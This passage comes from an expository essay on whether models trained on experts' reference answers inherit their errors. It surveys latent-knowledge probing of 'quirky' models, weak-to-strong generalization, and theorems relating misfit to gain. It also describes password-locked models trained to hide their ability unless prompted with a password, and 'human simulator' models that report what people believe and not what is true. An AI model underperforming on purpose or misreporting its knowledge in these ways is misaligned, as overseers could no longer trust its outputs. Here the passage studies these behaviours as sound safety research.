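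*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of how much readers learn from science news, gives some evidence that language models do not simulate human ignorance by default. The researchers wanted a model to answer questions as human readers do. People answered 35.2% of the questions correctly and 40.7% incorrectly, and said they did not know the answer to the other 24.1%. The model, when asked directly, was right 91.6% of the time. Telling it to play various kinds of reader lowered this only to 90.2%. Its accuracy fell to 39.1% only after the researchers limited what it could remember, let it say that it did not know, and changed how they sampled its answers.

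This is encouraging for the elicitation view, but the study prompted the model rather than training it to match people's answers. The readers also erred largely because they didn't know or remember something. An expert's firmly held mistaken belief may be much easier to imitate, because it is a definite claim that other people have probably written down.

A human simulator can also be more accurate than the actual humans. In one scenario from Christiano and colleagues, the person who labels the data knows about a break-in because she planned it. A simulator can fit her answers by simulating an observer who patiently checks for every trick that a human could think of. It would be more accurate than any ordinary observer, but it would still miss tricks that depend on facts no human understands. By analogy, a model that simulates the general practitioner on her most careful day would avoid her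 slips but keep her mistaken beliefs.

### Whether the truth survives inside the model

If training does teach a model to repeat wrong answers, it might overwrite what the model knew or change only what the model says. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to find out which happens in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They prepared 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with one set of correct answers and one set that followed a systematic error. For sums, the error was to accept a result only if its first digit was one too high. For questions about whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the wrong answers depended on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never".

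The researchers fine-tuned each model to give the correct answer when the name Alice appeared in the question and a systematically wrong one when the name was Bob. They did this with eight pretrained models and 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. They then trained probes on the models' internal activations for Alice's questions only, and applied them to Bob's. If a model still represented the truth while giving Bob's wrong answer, a probe should find it.

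The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and those trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the lower score to the higher one. The results were most reliable in the middle layers. In later layers, closer to the output, probes sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give.

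The elicitation side can point out that training on systematic errors did not erase the truth, and that the models did not learn every error easily. They had trouble learning the rules that an area's most populous city is its capital and that a book's author is anyone with the right first name. But they did learn most of the rules, and a user who asks a question in Bob's context gets the wrong answer regardless of what the middle layers represent. Getting the truth out requires an extra tool, such as a probe trained on some trusted examples, or the separate internal persona that *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains to reveal what the model knows.

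The experiment also did more to preserve the truth in the model than reference-matched training would. Half of each quirky model's training came from Alice, whose correct answers encouraged the model to keep the truth available. A policy trained on one physician's references has no such source of correct answers on the questions she always gets wrong. Most of the experiments also changed the models' parameters only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the parameters, the best probe recovered 69% of the difference instead of 76%, in a comparison that left out the largest model to save money. They used supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning would preserve as much of the truth.

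### Unasked questions, conventions and omissions

Experts can also hold a model back without making any mistakes, because they write reference answers only for questions they think they can answer. If the general practitioner writes mostly about common conditions, her desk handbook and the specialist literature will give the same answers to nearly all her questions. On those questions, a policy that answers from the handbook earns the same reward as one that answers from the specialist literature. Only a question about a rare disease would distinguish the two policies, and she either doesn't write that question or writes it without noticing that it is beyond her.

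The reply is that this selection also reduces errors. People make fewer mistakes on questions they find easy, so a model has fewer errors to copy from the references. The developers in Christiano and colleagues' scenario restrict the diamond questions for this reason. The specialist's answer also survives training without a reward, as long as nothing in training penalizes it. Mallen and colleagues' probes offer a little support, since they succeeded on questions harder than any they had trained on. But a probe that finds the truth is very different from a policy that states it.

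Matching also pulls a model toward its experts' conventions. When a metal-fatigue reference assumes $10^7$ load cycles, a model that uses the equally standard $10^6$ loses the reward. An author applies her conventions every time, so they are probably the most predictable part of her references, and a policy can learn them quickly. Christiano and colleagues point out that any arbitrary element in human answers lets a human simulator fit the data better than an honest reporter can, even if no answer is wrong.

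A model that adopts its experts' conventions loses little or no accuracy, and users may well want it to follow the usage of their profession. Omissions can be more serious. Suppose a physician names the right drug in each reference answer but never mentions that it reacts badly with a common painkiller. Some forms of grading give no credit for the warning and others lower the score for it, so the policy may learn to leave it out. The model can probably still give the warning if a user asks about painkillers, but patients who do not know to ask are the most at risk.

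Christiano and colleagues suggest a more lenient rule that penalizes an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative. They would also train an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. Under such a rule, the model could use $10^6$ cycles or add the warning without being penalized. The rule helps much less in the case of the patient with failing kidneys, because the expert is confident that her drug is the right one and would judge the true answer clearly worse unless the critic changed her mind.

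## What models learn from teachers weaker than themselves

Experiments can test both positions, because each predicts what happens when a model knows more than the person who wrote its training answers. It is hard to find a teacher who knows less than the model about questions whose answers can be checked. Most researchers have used a smaller language model as the teacher, because it makes plenty of mistakes and costs almost nothing to query.

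Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began this line of work at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on a weak model's answers and found that the strong models nearly always became more accurate than their teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. They used supervised fine-tuning and some prompting, but no reinforcement learning.

### A small model in the expert's place

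The researchers first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers, which made it a mediocre teacher. They then had it label new questions and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers and used its accuracy as the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect teaching. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, which was roughly at the level of GPT-2.

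The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The score is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the procedure with GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the student. Their tests require a model to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is right, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

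| Accuracy (%) | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Everyday situations (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student with confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On the science questions, the student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, so it recovered 46% of the gap. It must have been right where its teacher was wrong on at least 13.2% of the test questions, which means it gave many correct answers that its only teacher lacked. On the yes-or-no questions it recovered just 4%, although the ceiling was nearly as high. (The confidence loss in the third row is a change to the training that Burns and colleagues devised to make students copy less.)

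Burns and colleagues found a similar spread. Their first set of tasks was 22 standard language tests, again with two possible labels per question. Students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half.

The second task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. Students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Results improved when the small model taught a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one.

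The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people will prefer. Developers often use such a model as the grader in reinforcement learning. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people. They do not know why students did so much worse on reward modelling than on the language tests.

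Most of these tasks have only two labels, so a teacher's mistakes pass easily to the student. When the teacher is wrong, fine-tuning pushes the student toward a wrong answer that it can readily give. But in reference matching, a wrong free-form reference has no effect unless the policy sometimes makes the same mistake, so the experiments may overstate the harm from wrong references.

### How many of the mistakes a student copies

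On questions with two possible labels, a student model that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. In many cases, the student models trained by Burns and colleagues agreed with their teachers more often than that, so those students must have copied some of their teachers' mistakes.

The student copied its teacher more as training went on. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall within the first pass through the training questions. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered on the language tests and about 5 in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct answers. On the language tests, stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels was highest was 10 points worse than stopping when true accuracy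 was highest. A developer who has only expert-written references has the same problem finding the best moment to stop.

Burns and colleagues expect that plain fine-tuning on a teacher's labels would, with unlimited data, end in perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. Their students did better partly because training was short. Training a model to match reference answers has a similar long-run target, the answer the expert is most likely to have written. Weak-to-strong generalization describes how students perform after limited training, and further training may remove some of the gain.

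Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them and the training rewarded imitation. This result strongly favors the elicitation view. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited. In experiments with other kinds of teacher error, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate, which is consistent with the argument that predictable errors do the most damage.

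The confidence loss makes use of what the student already believes. Its training target for each question is a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the probability the teacher gives that the proposed answer is right, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own verdict rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 0.3, which would reverse its verdict. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still judges the answer right.

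With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this method raised the median gap recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But the method depends on the student's initial predictions being good. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and in Lang and colleagues' experiment on yes-or-no questions, the student scored 2.7 points below its teacher.

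Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, and replaced the teacher's label with the student's own when the predicted probability exceeded 80%. They also adjusted the remaining labels toward those of similar questions. With both changes, the student recovered 65% of the gap on science questions, 15% on yes-or-no questions and 35% on questions about everyday situations. A developer could similarly ignore an expert's reference answer when the policy is confident, but Lang and colleagues needed correct answers to another set of questions to train the student to make these predictions.

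Burns and colleagues also tested what their students represented internally. A simple classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's activations reached an average accuracy of 72% on some of the language tests. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning on correct labels directly. Learning from a flawed teacher had therefore made the truth easier to read from the activations. The classifier was also more accurate than the student's own answers. This is better evidence that such training leaves a model's internal representation of the truth intact than the quirky models described earlier, because those models had separate contexts for true and false answers, whereas these students had only one flawed teacher.

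### A ceiling known in advance

Fine-tuning on correct labels may not bring out everything a model can do, so the ceiling in these experiments is only an estimate. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models whose ability they knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks included writing programs and solving mathematics problems. These require full written answers, so they resemble reference matching more than choosing between two labels does.

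The researchers then fine-tuned the models, without the password, on answers from Llama 7B, which were worse than the models' own answers with the password. The models became more accurate than Llama 7B but often remained far less accurate than they were with the password. Fine-tuning on high-quality answers brought them close to that level on every task except explaining errors in code, so most of the shortfall must have come from Llama 7B's weaker answers. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models beat Llama 7B because they could not fully imitate it, including its mistakes.

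Students do tend to outperform their teachers, as the elicitation view predicts. But how much a model knows is a poor guide to how much it will show after training on a weak teacher's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues' models could show their ability as soon as they were given the password, yet training on weak answers drew out only part of it.

### Why a human expert may be easier to copy

A small language model differs from a human expert in ways that could make the results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were pretrained to predict human text, not the outputs of small models. A future model trained on human labels may find the human's answer easy to produce and give that, which is the human simulator's strategy. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes may therefore not hold for human mistakes. A larger model is probably better than a smaller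 one at predicting a general practitioner's beliefs, because pretraining text includes far more writing by doctors than by GPT-2.

Their other concern is that the pretraining text already contained the answers, or something close to them, because people had discussed simple science questions online. A superhuman model might have knowledge that no one has written down, which could be harder to draw out. In a small test of this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student still performed well above AlexNet.

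The second concern matters much less if "beyond the experts" is meant in the modest sense. The language tests are fairly similar to the general practitioner's case, because in both the right answer is already in the pretraining text.

Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the student with five examples labeled by the weak teacher, instead of fine-tuning it. For the largest students, this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Prompting with five correctly labeled examples also became competitive with fine-tuning on many tests. Much of the knowledge was therefore easy to draw out, and the teacher needed only to indicate the task. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting with weak labels.

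### Human labels, and no labels at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested human teachers on a task that models do much better than people. A model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one the man had written. Five annotators labelled 48 pairs for prompts and another 100 to measure human accuracy. They were right on 53.8% of the prompt pairs and 60% of the test pairs.

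With correct labels, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached about 80%. It did almost as well without external labels, and prompting it with human labels gave worse results than using no external labels.

To produce labels without people, the researchers searched for a set that made sense to the pretrained model as a whole. They gave each candidate set $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

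The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling post A more likely than post B to be the man's, and also B more likely than A. The search started from a few random labels, then added or revised labels one at a time and mostly kept changes that raised the score. The researchers then prompted the model with the resulting labels or fine-tuned it on them.

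The human labels were an extreme case. A two-way label that is right 53.8% of the time carries only about 0.004 bits about the true answer, so 48 of them carry about 0.2 bits, compared with 48 bits for correct ones. The model could learn almost nothing about the task from labels that poor, so the result is little guide to what happens with experts who are right 80% of the time. The researchers also used ordinary preference labels for chatbot responses, each from a single person. The advantage of the model's own labels was much smaller there: they gave 68.0% agreement with the majority of four people, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning on the human labels.

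The accuracy of labels also doesn't fully determine how useful they are. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and changed some at random until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from their search. In prompts, the randomly damaged labels always did substantially worse. The researchers suspect that the labels from their search fit the model's understanding of the task better. When only a hundred or so examples fit in a prompt, random mistakes do not average out well and can obscure what the task is, whereas the model's own mistakes at least follow a single idea that is close to the right one. Random mistakes have more chance to cancel out in long training on many references.

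The method failed completely when the right answer depended on personal taste. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun. They created pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and always counted that one as better. When told only to judge which poem was better, the model was no more accurate than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

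Only the person who holds a preference like this can supply it, however much latent knowledge the model has. Experts' reference answers include some similar choices, such as the load-cycle convention in the metal-fatigue question. The model needs references to learn these choices, even if it knows more about metal fatigue than the engineer who wrote them. This may also explain some of the poor results in reward modelling, where people's preferences are part of what the student has to learn.

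In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models, one on labels that a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model had produced using a version of their search, and the other on Anthropic's human labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train a chat assistant against each. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Another Anthropic reward model gave all the scores, so the comparison shows how well each assistant met the company's standard but cannot show that either exceeded it.

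### Gains that do not travel

A student that beats its teacher on familiar questions may have learned something that applies only to those questions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weaker teacher's labels for one collection of human preferences, then tested the models on other collections. The collections all concerned either helpfulness or harmlessness, but their prompts, response styles and labelling rules differed. The students were Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, and their teachers had 1 to 2 billion. Here too, all the training was supervised.

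Some gains disappeared on collections the student had not trained on. The Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that collection but only matched its teacher on RAIL. Another student, trained on UltraFeedback, beat its teacher by 1.74 points on that collection and by only 0.60 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, but by 5.79 on HelpSteer3. Three of the 12 students scored below their teachers even on the collection they had trained on.

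The paper's results are better than its title suggests, though. With plain fine-tuning, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 combinations of student and unfamiliar collection, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. The students fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar collections, but weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those points. The rest of the shortfall remained with correct labels, so most of the difficulty came from the change of preferences itself. A policy trained on one hospital's reference answers could have the same trouble at another hospital, even if the first hospital's physicians had made no mistakes.

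The percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading when the gap is tiny. One Qwen student beat its teacher by 0.82 points and recovered about 1,000% of the gap, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher.

Le and colleagues got more even results by penalizing the student when its internal activations moved away from those of the pretrained model. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains inside and outside the training domain. GRPO's usual penalty for drift may help in the same way, although it acts on the policy's outputs rather than its activations.

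### Weaker teachers in reinforcement learning

In most of these experiments, the student learned from labels or answers supplied to it. Two studies from 2026 come closer to reference matching because the student writes its own answers during training.

The simplest such method is on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each step the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With a weaker teacher, this can make the student worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student of 7 billion parameters that solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 51.3%. After training, the student's score fell to about 50%.

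Feng and colleagues say that most weak-to-strong methods train on the weak model's labels or probabilities, which "caps the student near the supervisor". There is a clear reason to expect this with on-policy distillation, because the student can fully satisfy the objective only by matching the teacher's probabilities at every token. But the claim is too strong for labels, since many of Burns and colleagues' students recovered half the gap or more. The difference probably arises because probabilities at every token convey far more about the teacher's habits than a single label does. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer, so in this respect reference matching is more like training on labels than like distillation.

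Feng and colleagues' solution is to teach the student what the small model learned, and not what it ended up doing. They had copies of the small model from before and after its own reinforcement learning, which had raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3%. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they computed

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

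and used it as the student's reward. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of a useful step from 2% to 8%, and the student already takes that step 30% of the time. Matching the teacher would pull the student down toward 8%. The change in the teacher's log probability is positive, about 1.4, so a reward based on it makes the step more likely still.

Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms shows that $\Delta$ equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant that is the same for all answers to the question. Together, the two copies of the small model therefore store an approximation of the reward used in its training. With this signal, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from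 56.7% to 63.1%, and a stronger student's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, got much worse results from the same idea and proposed another. Their student learns by GRPO from an automatic check of its answers. The weak teacher's change only alters the size of some of the updates. If $g$ is the update that the check calls for at some token, and $d$ is the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher there, the student uses

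$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d^\top g)\, d$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the paper's usual setting, the part of $g$ along $d$ grows by half and the rest stays the same. This part also grows if the update from the check points against the teacher's direction. If the check produces no update, $g$ and $\tilde g$ are both zero, so the teacher can speed up the student's learning but cannot give it a new goal.

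The table shows results for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Figures for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly the student improved as well as its final level.

| Percentage solved | AIME 2024 | Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
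| GRPO with no teacher | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Matching the teacher | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

Matching the teacher raised the student's score quickly at first, but the score then levelled off near the teacher's. Matching still beat Feng and colleagues' method on all three tasks. The starting points probably explain some of this conflict. Park and colleagues' student began far below its teacher and could improve by imitating it, whereas Feng and colleagues' student was already better than its teacher, so imitation could make it worse. Park and colleagues also took the rival method's settings from the original paper, although the method is sensitive to them. This evidence makes it hard to say how well the change in a weak model works as a reward by itself.

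Park and colleagues used a teacher from an early stage of its training, when it solved 29% of the logic puzzles, and the student it helped solved about 88%. A teacher's poor performance need not limit a student, provided that something more reliable determines which answers are right.

In these experiments an automatic check judged the student's answers, and the study gives no reason to think it was often wrong. The weak teacher only helped the student find good answers. In reference-matched reinforcement learning, the expert writes the answers that the check uses, so her mistakes affect the judging. If she regularly recommends the wrong drug for patients with failing kidneys, Park and colleagues' method could make the policy learn that mistake faster. To find out how much harm such mistakes do, researchers have to put errors into the reference answers.

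## When a learner can be more accurate than its teachers

In the weak-to-strong experiments, learners trained only on their teachers' answers usually became more accurate than the teachers. Theorists have two explanations. The teachers' errors may cancel out when the learner combines many answers, or the learner may be unable to reproduce the errors even though its training rewards it for doing so. The explanations differ in where the extra accuracy comes from and which errors limit it.

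### Averaging over many answers

Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such experts, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. But if they all learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no matter how many vote.

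Developers rarely collect several references for one question. A policy can still combine answers to different questions, as long as the questions don't reveal which references are wrong. Suppose a set of training questions asks for children's drug doses. The right method goes by weight, but some authors go by age, and nothing in a question shows which method its author used. If 70% of the references go by weight, and the policy goes by weight in a share $p$ of its answers, its average reward is

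$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The reward is highest when $p = 1$. That policy matches only 70% of the references but gets every dose right. A model trained by imitation to predict the references as well as possible instead copies their proportions, so it doses by weight 70% of the time and is no more accurate than the experts.

If 60% of the references base the dose on age instead, the policy with the highest reward gets every dose wrong, while an imitator would still get 40% right. Maximizing the reward makes the policy always give the most common answer, so it is more accurate than imitation when that answer is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

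The correct answer only has to be the most common one among the references, not a majority. If 40% of the references are right and the rest divide evenly among six wrong answers, each wrong answer makes up only 10%, so the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the correct answer.

Training approaches these extremes only if it continues long enough and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. If the policy starts with no preference among the answers, a share $q_y$ of the references gives answer $y$, and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy gives $y$ with probability

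$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{q_y/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{q_{y'}/\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, a 70% majority for the right method in the references becomes 98% in the policy's answers, and a 60% majority for the wrong one becomes 88%. The policy's earlier knowledge matters too. If it goes by weight in 90% of its answers before training, it still does so in 55% after training on references that are 60% wrong. With half the penalty, that falls to 14%.

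### Chess players and simulated experts

The formula also appears in Zhang and colleagues' theory of how imitators can surpass experts, with the sampling temperature in place of $\beta$. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers, and near zero the model gives the most probable one almost every time. They prove that a model that copies its experts' proportions exactly never beats the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, the model does beat the best expert if always giving the experts' most common answer would. A single expert can be enough, provided her errors are random. Reinforcement learning can thus train a model to favour the experts' most common answer, as an imitator does when it samples at a low temperature.

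The chess models had 50 million parameters and learned from records of games on the website Lichess. These records listed only moves and results, without a board or the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

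Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play much like players rated 1500 but make more random mistakes, and that such mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves of the 1500 group also varied less. If most players rated 1500 miss the same long-term plan, taking a vote among them won't correct the error.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The model also chose the move a strong chess program ranked best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say the result gives no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's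 reach.

Abreu and colleagues simulated the experts so that they could control what each one knew. They copied the structure of a database of real facts but invented all the names, so that no model could have seen the facts in pretraining. In one experiment, each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. GPT-2, fine-tuned on text by 100 such experts, answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. Most of what it had read was false, but the false answers varied from expert to expert, while the true one recurred. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

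Voting fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly in particular fields. When enough experts kept closely to their fields, the model was almost perfectly accurate.

A developer can do something similar by sending each question to a specialist, but this has a drawback. If one cardiologist writes every reference answer on heart failure, the subject identifies whose answer the policy has to match, and no other author's answers will offset her mistaken beliefs.

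Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born when one expert knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which names occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

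A model can therefore correctly answer questions that none of its reference authors could, using only facts they supplied. Here it had to rely on those facts, because its pretraining could not provide answers about invented names. In the general practitioner's case, however, if none of the reference authors knows the right treatment for the rare disease, no vote or combination of their answers will produce it, and the model has to get it from pretraining.

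### Errors that the learner cannot fit

In a hypothetical case, a drug's correct dose rises steadily with kidney function, but a physician uses only two doses, one for poor function and one for good. The student learned a finer measure of kidney function in pretraining, and it can learn only rules that make the dose a straight-line function of that measure.

| Kidney function (made-up scale) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
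|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose (mg) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Physician's dose | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Student's dose after training on the physician's | 13 | 21 | 29 | 37 |

The student's line is the straight line closest to the physician's doses, so it can't reproduce her sudden step. Her mean squared error is 25 and the student's is 5. This improvement of 20 equals the mean squared difference between their doses.

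Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. If $d$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

The last term, called the misfit, is the amount by which the student fails to fit the teacher's answers. The student improves on its teacher by at least this amount.

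The teacher's rule can be anything, but the result needs three assumptions about the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also one it can learn. This holds if developers train only the last layer of a network.
- The truth is one of those functions.
- Training finds the function that fits the teacher best.

In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point in space, and $d$ is the squared distance between two points. The predictions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, and training takes the student to the point in that region nearest the teacher. At that point, the lines to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the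 squared distance from student to truth. If the student can only come close to the truth, or has limited data, a weaker version with extra error terms still holds.

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, which included predicting the properties of molecules, the gain usually followed the misfit closely. But in simulations where they swapped the two models, so that the student had the poorer internal representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. A developer therefore can't tell from a policy's disagreement with its references alone whether the policy is more or less accurate than the experts who wrote them.

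The extra error terms can also be large. For one teacher on ESOL, a set of molecules, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error gave an estimate of −0.89 for the student's squared error, which can't be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39.

The physician's example also shows which of her errors the student would copy. If the student could use her two categories as well as its own measure, it would reproduce her doses exactly, and both the misfit and the improvement would be zero. If instead she added 5 mg to every dose, the student's line would also move up by 5 mg, though it would still be more accurate than she is, with an error of 30 compared with her 50.

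### When a disagreement is a correction

Most reference answers are not numbers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, in which a model gives a probability to each possible label. It also weakens the convexity assumption by letting the student mix several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

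If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a student's disagreement with its teacher doesn't guarantee that the student is more accurate. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of questions and the student disagrees with it on 15%. The student is wrong on only 5% if every disagreement corrects a mistake, but on 35% if every disagreement replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) worked out when a student's disagreements with its teacher are mostly corrections. They defined a neighbourhood for each example, such as all paraphrases of a sentence. A sentence that the teacher labels wrongly may have many neighbours that the teacher labels correctly. A student that treats neighbours alike can't copy the wrong label without also getting those neighbours wrong, which would reduce its agreement with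 the teacher.

For a student that always labels neighbours alike, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, their theorem reduces to

$$e \le m + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here $e$ is the student's true error rate, $m$ is how often it disagrees with the teacher, and $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. In the example where $\alpha$ is 20% and $m$ is 15%, the upper limit on the student's error is 35% when $c$ is 0, 20% (the same as the teacher's error) when $c$ is 0.5, and 5% when $c$ is 1.

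The researchers tested this with a very crude teacher, which judged whether a film review was positive by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible" and gave no answer if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the whole review. Among the negative reviews that the teacher labelled, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. Among the positive ones, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. $c$ was measured at 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student improved on the teacher where the theory predicted it would.

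When the teacher had no answer for a review, the student was also wrong on at most 16% of the negative reviews and at most 29% of the positive ones, while guessing would be wrong half the time. The teacher's two-word rule contains no general knowledge of how people praise or criticize films, so this ability must have come from pretraining. A student that only counted words could have copied the rule perfectly, but it would then have been no more accurate than the teacher.

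The same theory helps explain why the drug error for patients with failing kidneys is so hard to correct. If the physician recommends the wrong drug for nearly all such patients, most of the reference answers to similar questions are wrong too, so a student that treats similar questions alike can still learn the whole error.

### How far a student can get from its teacher

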